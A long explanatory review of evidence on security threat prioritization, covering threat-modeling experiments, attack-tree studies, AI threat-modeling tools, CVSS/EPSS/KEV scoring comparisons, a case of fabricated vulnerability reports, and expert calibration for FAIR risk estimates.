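Seven employees of a large truck and bus maker analyzed a system that lets a driver update a truck's software from a phone. Three used STRIDE, and the other four, one of whom was a trainee, used eSTRIDE. Each team had three hours of training and two three-hour working sessions.

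The STRIDE team documented 27 threats, and the researchers accepted 12 as correct. The other 15 lacked enough detail to judge. One read, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The team had agreed that someone could hack the phone but had not discussed how. The eSTRIDE team documented 13 threats, and the researchers accepted all of them as correct. For the same phone threat, the eSTRIDE team wrote down which data an attacker could collect and what the data would give access to.

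The 2019 paper excludes the vague entries when calculating precision, which gives the STRIDE team 100%. A later paper on the same lists counts them as errors, which lowers the team's precision to 44%. Thirteen of the 15 vague entries concerned low-priority threats, so the team lost little by describing them badly. But one concerned a high-priority threat that the eSTRIDE team had described properly.

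The eSTRIDE team found eight high-priority threats. The STRIDE team found four, all among the eight. It saw no weakness or attack where the other four were, and in one case it wrote that repudiation was not a problem.

Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues then repeated the comparison at a younger company that tests self-driving technology, where two teams of three security novices analyzed a test simulator. They published both cases in a longer paper, also called *Finding Security Threats That Matter*.

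| | Truck maker: STRIDE | Truck maker: eSTRIDE | Self-driving company: STRIDE | Self-driving company: eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats listed | 27 | 13 | 52 | 46 |
| Correct | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
| Correct and high-priority | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Working time | 3 h 50 min | 5 h 10 min | 7 h | 5 h 45 min |

Extra time doesn't explain why the eSTRIDE teams found more high-priority threats. At the truck maker, the eSTRIDE team worked about a third longer but found twice as many, and at the self-driving company, the eSTRIDE team found more in less time. By the end of the first working day at the truck maker, however, the STRIDE team had found three of its four high-priority threats, while the eSTRIDE team was still working on its diagram and had found one. A company that can spare only one afternoon might do better with plain STRIDE.

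At the self-driving company, the eSTRIDE team found 15 high-priority threats but missed two of the six that the STRIDE team found. Together the teams found 17, and only four were on both lists. This small overlap suggests that both teams missed others. If they searched independently, the best estimate of the total is 6 × 15 / 4, or about 22. The true number is probably higher, because some threats are easy for everyone to spot, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

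The evidence for eSTRIDE is promising but weak. Each company had only one team per method, and the best of Scandariato and colleagues' teams found more than six times as many correct threats as the worst with the same method. If STRIDE and eSTRIDE were equally good, both comparisons would still favor eSTRIDE by chance one time in four. The researchers also had a stake in eSTRIDE and helped to pick the teams at the truck maker. They set the priorities used to judge the teams' results, although they checked unclear cases with the companies. They may have judged importance much as an analyst using eSTRIDE would, by asking which assets matter most.

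### How well teams rated their own threats

The STRIDE teams ranked the threats they found as high, medium or low, but the eSTRIDE teams did not rank theirs. Tuma and colleagues briefly compare the STRIDE teams' ratings with their own.

At the truck maker, where most participants had security training, the team's ratings matched the researchers' 73% of the time. The two groups agreed well on low-priority threats. In most disagreements, the team rated a threat medium and the researchers rated it high. A company that fixes only the threats it rates high would leave these unfixed.

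The novices at the self-driving company matched the researchers' ratings only 32% of the time, while choosing among three levels at random would match about 33% of the time. The novices' errors also went in the opposite direction. The researchers lowered half of the novices' ratings from high to medium, and a team that rates too many threats high still has to decide which to fix first.

These percentages measure only agreement between two sets of opinions. The companies differed in expertise, but they also analyzed different systems. Still, the gap is large and fits what Tuma and colleagues saw in the sessions. The experts argued at length about whether an attack was feasible and discarded many threats inside the system's trust boundaries. The novices rarely discussed feasibility. They found almost twice as many correct threats per hour, but a smaller share of their threats were high-priority.

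Tuma and colleagues report that those arguments about feasibility tended to turn into estimating probabilities, which the teams found difficult and which could stall the whole analysis. Teams can't rank threats by risk without considering likelihood, so ranking may depend most on the slowest part of the analysis.

A cleaner test would give everyone the same list of threats and ask them only to rank it. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) describes a plan for a similar experiment, in which half the students would look for threats and the other half would prioritize a list the researchers supplied.

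### Understanding an attack tree

Experiments on attack trees have mostly tested whether people can read them. Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements*, tested 25 students, researchers and professors, most of whom had never studied the notation. An attack-defense tree is an attack tree that also shows countermeasures, and the attacker's ways around them. After a training video, participants did three kinds of task:

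- On true-or-false questions about abstract trees, with letters in place of attacks, they got 78% right.
- On yes-or-no questions about concrete trees, such as one for burgling a house, they got 91% right.
- When they had to extend a tree to fit a new situation, they got 61% right.

Guessing alone would score 50% on the first two tasks, so the scores overstate how much participants knew. Someone who knew the answers to 57% of the true-or-false questions and guessed the rest would score about 78%. Extending a tree is closer to an analyst's work, and the score on that task was not significantly above 60%, the level that two of the researchers had chosen as sufficient. Participants still rated the notation 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use and 3.9 for usefulness.

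Participants in this experiment did not have to assign a probability or cost to any leaf, or decide which branch to block first. A person can read every AND and OR in Schneier's tree for the safe correctly but still guard against the wrong attack because they misjudged the cost of a bribe.

*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) summarizes two experiments that compared attack trees with misuse cases, which describe step by step how someone could abuse a function of a system. Opdahl and Sindre ran one with students, and Karpati and colleagues ran the other in industry. In both, people identified more threats with attack trees, though the difference was not statistically significant in the industrial experiment. The number of threats found does not show how important they are.

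Experiments comparing risk assessment methods don't always replicate. Mbaka and Tuma describe an experiment by Labunets and colleagues in which a visual method was better than a textual one for identifying threats. When researchers repeated the experiment, the two methods produced threats of equivalent quality.

### Threat models of AI systems

Few of these experiments involve AI systems. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) tested ThreatFinderAI, a tool that reads a diagram of an AI system and lists known threats to each asset. Four experts first built a threat model of a real platform for sharing clinical data and training models on it, and found 44 threats. Seven people with no security background, including a pharmacist and a lawyer, then used the tool to re-create the experts' work.

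Four of the seven, including the pharmacist, found all the relevant threats. Their recall was far higher than the STRIDE students' 36%, but the tasks were very different. The tool's library held 96 threats, including all 44 of the experts', so participants had to recognize threats rather than think of them. Accepting the entire library would have given a participant perfect recall and, if only the experts' 44 threats were relevant, 46% precision. Von der Assen and colleagues don't report precision, though they note that users still had to discard less relevant threats. The experiment supports using a good library, especially for teams without a security expert, but it doesn't show that novices can tell which entries matter.

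A second trial came closer to ranking by deployment context, because facts about the deployment narrowed the list of threats. A law firm was considering whether to have a language model draft its objection letters. It chose the confidentiality of customer data as its main concern, and the tool listed six threats to it. The firm would not train a model on the data, so the analysis dropped the three threats that arise during training. The firm already faced one of the remaining three, theft from its existing customer database. The two new threats were leaks through the prompt and sensitive material in the model's output.

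The tool then simulated losses much as FAIR does, but these results are harder to trust. For departing customers, the inputs were zero to five events in ten years at 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each. Five events at the highest cost would come to 2.5 million francs, yet the simulation gave a one-in-five chance of losing more than 2.67 million, which doesn't seem to follow from those ranges. Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that they lack the data to show that the estimates are right.

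### Language models as assistants

Mbaka and Tuma's 2024 paper also reports a pilot experiment on whether a language model helps people tell real threats from false ones. They gave 41 students two common software tasks, updating a code repository on GitHub and deploying a program with Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. Each task came with five real threats and five false ones. Students could use ChatGPT-3.5, a data-flow diagram, both or neither. The last column of the table adds together the real threats students accepted and the false ones they rejected.

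| Help | Real threats accepted, of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, of 10 | Correct judgments, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

ChatGPT-3.5 on its own made students more likely to accept any threat, real or bogus, but hardly changed how many threats they judged correctly overall. It could still help a team that worries more about missing a threat than about wasted work. Students with both aids accepted bogus threats almost as often as real ones, though with about ten students in each group, that result may be partly due to chance.

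Every student who used ChatGPT-3.5 accepted its first answer. That model is far weaker than current ones, so its errors are a poor guide to theirs. People may be even less inclined to check a better model's answers.

One of the bogus threats shows how hard it is to write an answer key without a deployment in mind. In this threat, an outsider submits malicious code to a GitHub repository. Mbaka and Tuma classed it as bogus because repository owners can turn on rules that protect the code from such changes. Before answering, a careful analyst would want to know whether the particular repository has those rules turned on.

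Grofsky (2025) built AegisShield, a tool that uses language models to generate STRIDE threats from a description of a system. The study compared more than 8,000 of these threats with 243 that experts had written for 15 case studies. The two sets were close in meaning, according to a measure of text similarity. The tool linked 85.4% of its threats to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods.

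A generated threat can resemble an expert's and match a real attack technique but still be impossible in the system being analyzed. For example, "an attacker makes the model send out private files" describes something real attackers do, but the summarizer in deployment A can't send anything. AegisShield also produces DREAD ratings for its threats. Grofsky's three hypotheses are about how readable the threats are, how closely they resemble the experts' and how often they match ATT&CK. None is about whether the ratings put the threats in the right order.

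## Severity scores checked against recorded exploitation

Researchers can compare a ranking of flaws in ordinary software with what attackers later did. Public databases list the flaws, archives preserve each flaw's daily scores, and governments and security companies record many of the attacks. AI systems have no comparable record, so ordinary software shows how well prioritization works under the best conditions available.

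Most publicly known flaws have a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which the nonprofit MITRE maintains. NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) republishes the entries with severity scores.

### CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the KEV catalog

A CVSS base score comes from eight ratings. Four describe how hard the attack is: whether it works over a network, how complex it is, what privileges the attacker needs and whether a victim has to do something, such as open a file. Three describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The eighth, scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the component that has the flaw. Each rating corresponds to a fixed number. In version 3.1, which is still the most widely used, a flaw whose damage doesn't spread gets

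exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality)(1 − integrity)(1 − availability)]

base score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place.

A flaw that lets anyone on the internet easily take full control of a program, without an account or a victim's help, scores 9.8. Its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, and its impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87. The sum, 9.76, is rounded up to 9.8. A flaw can score higher only if its damage extends beyond the vulnerable program.

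CVSS also has optional threat metrics, called temporal metrics before version 4, which adjust the score for facts such as whether attackers have working exploit code. Its optional environmental metrics adjust the score for the organization's own setup. For example, the 9.8 falls to 6.6, from critical to medium, if the network is arranged so that an attacker must already be on the machine and the machine matters little. In its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, strongly recommends using both kinds because base scores describe the worst case on no particular system. According to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, CVSS "is not a measure of risk."

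Many organizations use the base score anyway. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 people who rate flaws with CVSS for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*. In their data file, *CVSS – Main Survey – Results*, 108 respondents said their workplace mainly uses the base score unchanged, and 51 said it applies the environmental metrics. The paper says 55% use the optional scores, but in the data file 55% is the share who use the base score without them.

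EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw anywhere in the next 30 days, not in one particular organization. It uses a statistical model trained on past attacks, with inputs that include the flaw's age, vendor and description, online mentions and published exploit code. The scores change daily. Roytman and Jacobs presented the first version in *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System* (2019), limiting it to 16 variables so that it could run in a spreadsheet. They estimated that attackers had exploited only about 5% to 7% of flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or more. Version 4 came out in March 2025 and version 5 in June 2026.

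SSVC, or Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, produces a decision instead of a number. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, describe the version from CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. An analyst follows a decision tree with four branching points:

- whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, or exploit code is public;
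- whether the flaw gives them partial or total control;
- whether they could automate the attack;
- how much harm it would do to the organization's mission and to public well-being.

The four possible outcomes, Track, Track*, Attend and Act, range from fixing the flaw in a routine update to fixing it as soon as possible. Somebody has to judge the last branching point because it requires knowledge of the deployment.

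CISA's KEV catalog lists flaws that attackers have already used. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) reports that CISA launched the catalog in 2021 and adds a flaw only when there is clear evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as a patch. US civilian agencies typically have two to three weeks to fix a newly listed flaw.

### CVSS and EPSS with the same budget

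A fair comparison requires scores that predate the outcome and lists of equal length. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) reconstructed the CVSS and EPSS scores that each flaw had 30 days after publication, then took the top 5% of flaws by each score. A flaw counted as a success if CISA added it to the KEV catalog within the next 180 days. The study excluded flaws that CISA had already listed by day 30, since a team needs no score to know about those.

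They did this separately for flaws published from March 17 to December 31, 2025, and for those published in the first quarter of 2026. The table adds what a random choice of 5% would catch on average.

| | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws to choose from | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Places on each list | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws later added to KEV | 40 | 11 |
| On the EPSS list | 16 | 3 |
| On the CVSS list | 5 | 4 |
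| On both lists | 2 | 2 |
| On neither list | 21 | 6 |
| Expected from a random list | 2 | 0.6 |

For 2025, EPSS did much better. Fourteen of the 40 flaws were only on the EPSS list, and three were only on the CVSS list. If the flaws were independent, two equally good scores would produce a split this uneven about one time in 80. Martinuz and Ceravolo did not run this test because the flaws may not be independent. The early 2026 split of four to three is too close to favor either score.

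In 2025, 21 of the 40 flaws that CISA later listed were on neither list. A team that fixed everything on the two lists would have fixed 3,570 flaws, including the other 19. The top 10% by EPSS alone, 3,837 flaws, included 20 of the 40. Adding the CVSS list therefore helped about as much as lengthening the EPSS list. Even the shorter EPSS list required about 120 fixes for each flaw that CISA later listed.

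The 30-day wait also affects the result because it excludes many of the flaws that attackers used soonest. By day 30, CISA had listed 92 of the flaws published in 2025, more than twice as many as it added in the following 180 days. When Martinuz and Ceravolo moved the decision to day 7, the EPSS list contained 23 of 60 later KEV entries and the CVSS list contained 14. For early 2026, the EPSS list contained six of 16 and the CVSS list contained five.

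### Ties at 9.8

The CVSS scale has at most 101 values, and many flaws share the 9.8 calculated above. In the 2025 group, 241 flaws scored higher than 9.8 and 3,743 scored exactly 9.8. The CVSS list, which was meant to rank flaws by severity, had 1,919 places, leaving 1,678 to fill from the flaws tied at 9.8. Martinuz and Ceravolo gave those places to the flaws published first, so publication date determined which flaws filled 87% of the list.

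Of the 40 flaws that CISA later listed, three had CVSS scores above 9.8 and six scored exactly 9.8. The tie-breaking rule picked two of the six, for a CVSS total of five. Other choices among the tied flaws could have given a total anywhere from three to nine, and random choice would have averaged 5.7. All of these totals are well below the EPSS total of 16, so EPSS leads in 2025 regardless of the tie-breaking rule.

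CVSS's lead over EPSS in early 2026 depends on how ties were broken. There were 1,434 tied flaws for the last 589 places on the CVSS list, which were filled in order of publication and ran out among flaws published on February 11. Three of the tied flaws that CISA later listed were published before that date and made the list, while a fourth, published on March 11, did not. Depending on which tied flaws were chosen, the CVSS list could have included between one and five flaws that CISA later listed. Random choice would give an average of 2.6, slightly below the three on the EPSS list.

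A real team would do better to break ties using deployment context. Among 3,743 flaws with the same score, it can discard those in software it doesn't run, then start with those in programs that outsiders can reach. Its choice then depends mostly on facts that the base score leaves out.

### The EPSS makers' own results

Empirical Security, the company that maintains EPSS, reports much better performance. Its *Introducing EPSS v4* compares EPSS with a common policy of fixing every flaw that scores 7 or more on CVSS. That policy means fixing 50.7% of all flaws. It covers 74.6% of those that attackers exploit in the next 30 days, but only about 6% of the fixes go to exploited flaws. With EPSS, a team can get roughly the same coverage by fixing 6% of all flaws, and 47% of the fixes go to exploited ones.

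Martinuz and Ceravolo's equivalent of that 47% was 0.83%, but the two tests count different flaws. Empirical Security counts any flaw, old or new, with recorded exploitation activity, about 12,000 a month. Martinuz and Ceravolo count only recent flaws that CISA had not yet listed. Old flaws with a history of attacks are easier to predict, especially for a model that uses past attacks as an input. They are also common. In Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, 38% of current exploitation attempts target flaws published more than ten years ago. The 47% is therefore a better guide for a team working through its whole backlog, and the 0.83% for one sorting through last month's new flaws.

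Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a score of 0.633 for version 5, against 0.514 for version 4 on the same data from May 4, 2026. On this measure, a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.025. The 23% improvement is the makers' own figure, and Martinuz and Ceravolo's results are all for version 4. Empirical Security also recalibrated the probabilities to match observed exploitation more closely. Calibration matters to anyone who uses the probabilities to calculate expected loss, but the announcement includes no calibration figures.

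### Conflicting scores

Different scoring systems may rank the same flaws differently. Koscinski and colleagues compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a machine-learned score called the Exploitability Index on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. Only five flaws ranked in the top 100 of all four systems. When the researchers sorted the scores into bands, agreement beyond chance was close to zero for every pair of systems.

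Part of that disagreement comes from grouping the scores into ten bands. Most EPSS probabilities are tiny, so nearly every flaw falls into the lowest band, while most CVSS scores fall into the higher ones. Two systems could therefore rank the flaws identically and still appear to disagree. The rank correlation between CVSS and EPSS was weak to moderate.

Koscinski and colleagues also examined the past EPSS scores of all 1,226 flaws then in the KEV catalog. Before CISA listed them, only 19.9% had reached a score of 0.5, and 22.4% had no score. The researchers conclude that EPSS may not be a reliable predictor of exploitation. The missing scores are a weakness, but the low ones don't show that the probabilities were wrong. If 50,000 flaws each have a 1% chance of exploitation, attackers will exploit about 500 of them, all with low scores. The scores also go back to 2021, when EPSS was a 16-variable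 model.

CVSS looks better in the same study only if false alarms are ignored. Of the 600 Microsoft flaws, 13 were in the KEV catalog, and 12 of those scored at least 7. However, more than half of all 600 flaws also scored at least 7.

The study can't show whether SSVC predicts exploitation, because the raters marked a flaw as actively exploited if it was in the KEV catalog. But it shows how much the SSVC result depends on the organization's circumstances. With low stakes for the mission and public well-being, eight of the 13 KEV flaws were rated Attend and five Track. With medium stakes, eight were rated Act and five Attend, and with high stakes all 13 were rated Act. The other three scores, as the researchers used them, would be the same for every organization.

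Shimizu and Hashimoto combined the sources in a method that keeps a flaw if it is in the KEV catalog or has an EPSS score of at least 0.088, then drops it if its CVSS score is below 7. On 28,377 flaws, this cut the urgent work by about 95% and still covered 85.6% of the flaws that security vendors reported as exploited. The rule is simple and uses only free data. But a flaw could already be in the KEV catalog when the method picked it, so the 85.6% includes attacks that CISA had already confirmed and does not measure how well the method predicts exploitation.

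### Disagreement among raters

CVSS scores also depend on who assigns them. Each participant in Wunder and colleagues' survey rated four of eight real flaws from short descriptions. For all five flaws the researchers used to examine scope, about 60% of participants rated it unchanged and 40% rated it changed. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Only a flaw with changed scope can score above 9.8, so whether a flaw ranks above the many tied at that score depends on scope, the metric with the least agreement.

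Participants also disagreed about what counts as user interaction. In one flaw, an attacker stores malicious code in a file on a website, and the code runs when someone opens the page. Of 97 participants, 57 counted opening the page as user interaction and 40 did not. Counting user interaction lowers the score of a flaw that would otherwise get 9.8 to 8.8, below the cutoff for both of Martinuz and Ceravolo's CVSS lists.

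Nine months later, 59 participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% gave at least one a different severity level. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. Participants who consulted the official documents while rating were more accurate, but about 30% of participants had never read them. The same ambiguities affect CVSS ratings of attacks on AI systems.

The survey may exaggerate the problem, because raters usually know more about a flaw than a short description tells them. But organizations that routinely rate flaws also disagree. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 05/05/2026* (2026) compares NVD's ratings of 40 flaws with those of VulDB, another vulnerability database. Of the 320 individual ratings, 220 (68.8%) matched. For one flaw, VulDB rated the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, while NVD rated the damage to confidentiality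 and integrity as high because the description listed nothing that would limit it.

These differences affect which flaws a team fixes. About 63% of the flaws in Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 group had a CVSS score from an organization other than NVD. When the researchers discarded those scores, the CVSS list included only one later KEV entry instead of five, and in early 2026 none instead of four. One flaw published in December 2025 had an outside score of 9.9 after a week, which put it on the CVSS list. By day 30, an NVD score of 8.8 had replaced the outside score, and the flaw dropped off the list. Its EPSS score had meanwhile risen from 3.5% to 63.8%, and CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog in March.

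### Invented flaws

A ranking also depends on the flaws being real. In July 2026, a new GitHub account published 55 reports of flaws, many in SQLite, a widely used database program. Researchers at the security company JFrog checked the reports and concluded that 54 of the 55 were fabricated, apparently by a language model (Berger, 2026, *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*).

The researchers compared the reports with SQLite's source code and ran the supposed attacks on the official releases. One report cited line 3,555 of a file that has 2,706 lines. Others named functions that the affected version didn't contain. None of the six attacks that Berger describes caused a crash, and some were not valid database commands. Yet the six reported flaws had CVSS scores from 7.5 to 9.8, and Red Hat at first gave one of them 10.0.

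Berger writes that virtually anyone can submit a flaw to MITRE and propose a score, and that nobody has to reproduce the flaw. In a 2026 post on the SQLite user forum, a contributor complained that MITRE demands validation only when someone wants an entry removed. In this case, according to Coopersmith's *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (2026), MITRE seems to have rejected the whole batch on the day JFrog published its findings.

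A CVSS base score is easy to fake because it can be based entirely on a written description. In early 2026, there were 152 flaws in the top 1% by CVSS, so 54 invented flaws with scores of 10.0 would have taken up more than a third of that list. EPSS has some protection because nobody can attack a flaw that doesn't exist, but its inputs include online mentions and published exploit code, and the invented reports came with supposed exploit code. The KEV catalog is the hardest of the three to fake an entry in because CISA requires evidence of real attacks. Berger also warns that an AI agent assigned to fix flaws might write a patch for code that isn't there.

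Tools that rely on the CVE list cannot rank flaws that are missing from it. On October 5, 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 flaws that were public but had no CVE record.

### Exploited somewhere, but not necessarily here

The KEV catalog is an incomplete record of exploitation. It had 1,226 entries when Koscinski and colleagues studied it, while Empirical Security sees signs of attacks on about 12,000 flaws a month. Some of the flaws that Martinuz and Ceravolo counted as failures were probably under attack, so the true share of useful fixes on both lists may be higher. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues note in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) that a dangerous flaw can stay out of the catalog because its vendor hasn't acknowledged it or has no patch. The catalog also requires a clear remedy, which makes it a poor fit for prompt injection, since that has no complete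 fix.

A few flaws can change the result because there were only 40 successes in one period and 11 in the next. Martinuz and Ceravolo write that neither period supports a general verdict on CVSS or EPSS. The evidence still favors EPSS over the CVSS base score for choosing which flaws to examine first, but a team that relies on either will miss many of the flaws that attackers later exploit.

Neither the CVSS base score nor EPSS contains any facts about the deployment. According to Cyentia, fewer than 5% of exploited flaws reach more than 10% of organizations. If a flaw has an EPSS score of 50% and attacks on it would reach one organization in ten, the average organization's chance of facing an attack is about 5%. A particular organization's chance could be zero if it doesn't run the software, or far above 5% if it is the kind of target the attackers want.

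Hellsten and colleagues compared scores on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power-grid network that attackers struck in 2015. They explain that EPSS scores for industrial equipment are very low because criminals have trouble making money from attacking a substation. A low score is therefore weak evidence of safety for a grid operator whose likely attacker is a hostile state. The researchers also converted the 30-day scores to yearly ones by assuming that the chance of exploitation stays the same all year, an assumption they call naive. Under it, a 1% chance in 30 days becomes about 11.5% in a year.

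An EPSS score is the chance that attackers exploit a flaw anywhere, not the number of attempts that a FAIR analysis needs. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* presents EPSS as a measure of only the threat part of a FAIR analysis and says the rest must come from other methods. For the email agent in deployment B, the team would still have to find its own figures for attempts, success and loss.

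## How accurate the estimates fed into FAIR are

Few companies have enough records to calculate the figures FAIR needs, so analysts usually ask experts for ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. If the ranges are wrong, the dollar figures calculated from them will probably be wrong too. Researchers have some evidence on how accurate security experts are, and less on whether training improves their estimates. No published study seems to compare a set of finished FAIR forecasts with the losses that followed, although insurers may have done so privately.

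### Security experts and known answers

In *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues used a cyber defense exercise to check experts' estimates. Fifteen experts who took part in the exercise judged how three factors change an attacker's chance of running code on someone else's machine. The factors were the attacker's access, the availability of exploits for flaws that CVSS rates High or Medium, and non-executable memory, which stops a computer from running data as code. The experts thought that access mattered most and that non-executable memory had no significant effect. The researchers compared these estimates with attacks during the exercise and concluded that experts give "fairly inaccurate advice" on questions this general.

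In *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, Holm and Sommestad (2017) made 1,223 attempts to break into machines, using ready-made exploits they chose from the results of automated scans. Eight attempts (0.65%) succeeded, all with the same exploit. An expert could not give one good estimate of the chance that an attempt succeeds here, because one exploit sometimes worked and the rest never did. The 0.65% rate also describes novices who can't adapt their tools, so it would be too low for a skilled attacker.

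Companies can't easily tell which experts to trust. *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance* (Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, 2014) analyzed four cybersecurity surveys with 271 participants in total. Neither experience nor self-rated knowledge had a significant correlation with calibration. Agreement with other experts did, but the average correlation was only 0.407, which accounts for about 17% of the variation.

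Assessors' confidence isn't much help in judging the accuracy of their estimates either. In *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018), 73 people rated 30 software flaws with CVSS. Security professionals were confident in 48% of their ratings, about the same as security students (51%).

Agreement among experts can also mislead. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined 40 panels from many fields, in which 698 experts answered questions with known answers. Agreement within a panel did not predict how well the panel performed. Experts whose ranges contained or missed the true answer on the same questions as their colleagues' ranges tended to be the better experts in accurate panels but the worse ones in inaccurate panels. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) similarly warns that its own experts might all be far from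 the true values.

### Cooke's classical model

If credentials, confidence and agreement are poor guides to accuracy, a company can test its experts instead. In Cooke's classical model, each expert gives a low, middle and high value for every quantity the company wants to know. The expert should think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low value and a 5% chance of being above the high one. Each expert also gives these three values for test questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn.

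*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) explains how the model turns experts' test answers into weights. The first score, statistical accuracy, is roughly the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. On a ten-question test, a calibrated expert's 90% ranges would miss two or more true values about 26% of the time, so two misses are no cause for concern. They would miss seven or more only about nine times in a million. The full score also depends on whether the true values fall equally often above and below the expert's middle values.

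The second score, information, rewards narrow ranges. An expert who says that the email agent in deployment B will face between one and a million attacks a year is almost certainly right, but the range is too wide for the team to use. The model multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and gives no weight to anyone below a cutoff for statistical accuracy. Accuracy scores differ so much that narrow ranges can't make up for many misses. Across 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, the best expert's accuracy score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

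Most of the experts in those studies were poorly calibrated. Only 93 of 320 (29%) passed a standard statistical test of accuracy, according to Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia. The studies cover many subjects, so the figure is only a rough guide to what security teams should expect.

Colson and Cooke compared the weighted panels with panels in which every expert counted equally. They set the weights using 80% of the test questions and scored both versions on the rest. The weighted panels did better in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that rewards both accuracy and narrow ranges. If weighting made no difference, a result this good would occur about one time in a thousand. But the gain came from narrower ranges, and the equally weighted panels were more statistically accurate on the remaining questions. A FAIR team that worries mainly about overconfidence could reasonably count its experts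 equally.

The way a team combines experts' ranges also affects accuracy. Suppose one expert thinks B will face 10 to 30 attempts a year and another thinks 200 to 600. Averaging the low ends and the high ends gives 105 to 315, which excludes everything the first expert thought likely. If both experts' probability distributions are log-normal, averaging the distributions instead gives a 90% range of about 11 to 530, which reflects their disagreement. In 18 of the 33 studies, panel estimates made by averaging the ends of the ranges failed the same accuracy test that most individual experts failed.

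Averaging experts' single best guesses is less accurate than combining their probability distributions and taking the median. Cooke reports that, across 49 panels, the average guess was off by a mean of about 1,472 times the true value, largely because of a few enormous errors. The median of the combined distributions was off by 3.8 times the true value with equal weights and 2.2 times with performance weights. Even the smallest of these errors is too large for many budget decisions.

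Security researchers have used the model where they lacked measurements. Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt (2012), in *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks*, applied it to 24 attack scenarios because there were no quantitative data on how hard such attacks are. Redondo, Ríos Insua and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks*, used it to weight experts' estimates of a company's chance of suffering a harmful attack. One of the test questions was how many new types of ransomware had appeared in the past year.

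An expert can do well on that question by following security news, but this may not help them estimate the chance that one company suffers a harmful attack. In Redondo and colleagues' worked example, an expert puts that chance at 5% if a scan finds no infected devices and 25% if it finds that 1% are infected. When the scan finds that 0.075% are infected, their formula gives 5.7%. If the expert had said 10% instead of 5%, the formula would have given 10.8%. Experts' answers to the test questions can't be used to determine whether 5% or 10% is right.

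### Calibration training

Hubbard and Seiersen argue in *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016) that training can correct much of this overconfidence. Trainees answer general knowledge questions, state how sure they are or give a 90% range, and see how often they were right before they estimate cyber risks. In the version Battaglioni and colleagues describe, the expert gives one probability for each threat and a 90% range for the loss, and a Monte Carlo simulation combines them.

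The argument for training is plausible, because people tend to give ranges that are too narrow whatever they are estimating. If a trainee's 90% ranges contain the answer only half the time, and the errors follow a normal distribution, the ranges need to be about 2.4 times as wide. The trainee could apply the same correction when estimating the hours needed to investigate a leak or the cost of a lawyer. But widening a range doesn't help much if its center is far from the true value.

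Trainees learn even less about small probabilities from trivia questions. Suppose a trainee gives each of 50 unlikely statements a 1% chance of being true. The chance that none is true is 61% if the trainee is right and 95% if the correct probability is 0.1%. The trainee will probably see no true statements in either case, though the difference between 1% and 0.1% would change the expected loss from a rare breach tenfold.

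Research on other professions also suggests that a short course isn't enough. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) reviews studies in which some kinds of expert were very well calibrated and others very poorly. The well-calibrated experts received consistent, detailed feedback on their errors, and long experience without it did not help. Security teams can get this feedback on common events, such as monthly phishing emails, but seldom on major breaches. Good results on trivia questions are therefore weak evidence that their estimates of rare losses have improved.

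### Why finished forecasts are hard to test

Peters and Eian (2026), in *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events*, come closest to testing the estimates fed into FAIR. They predicted which computers would be involved in a security incident the following week, using 12 weeks of records from 110,924 machines at 23 organizations. They trained their model only on the weeks before the one it forecast.

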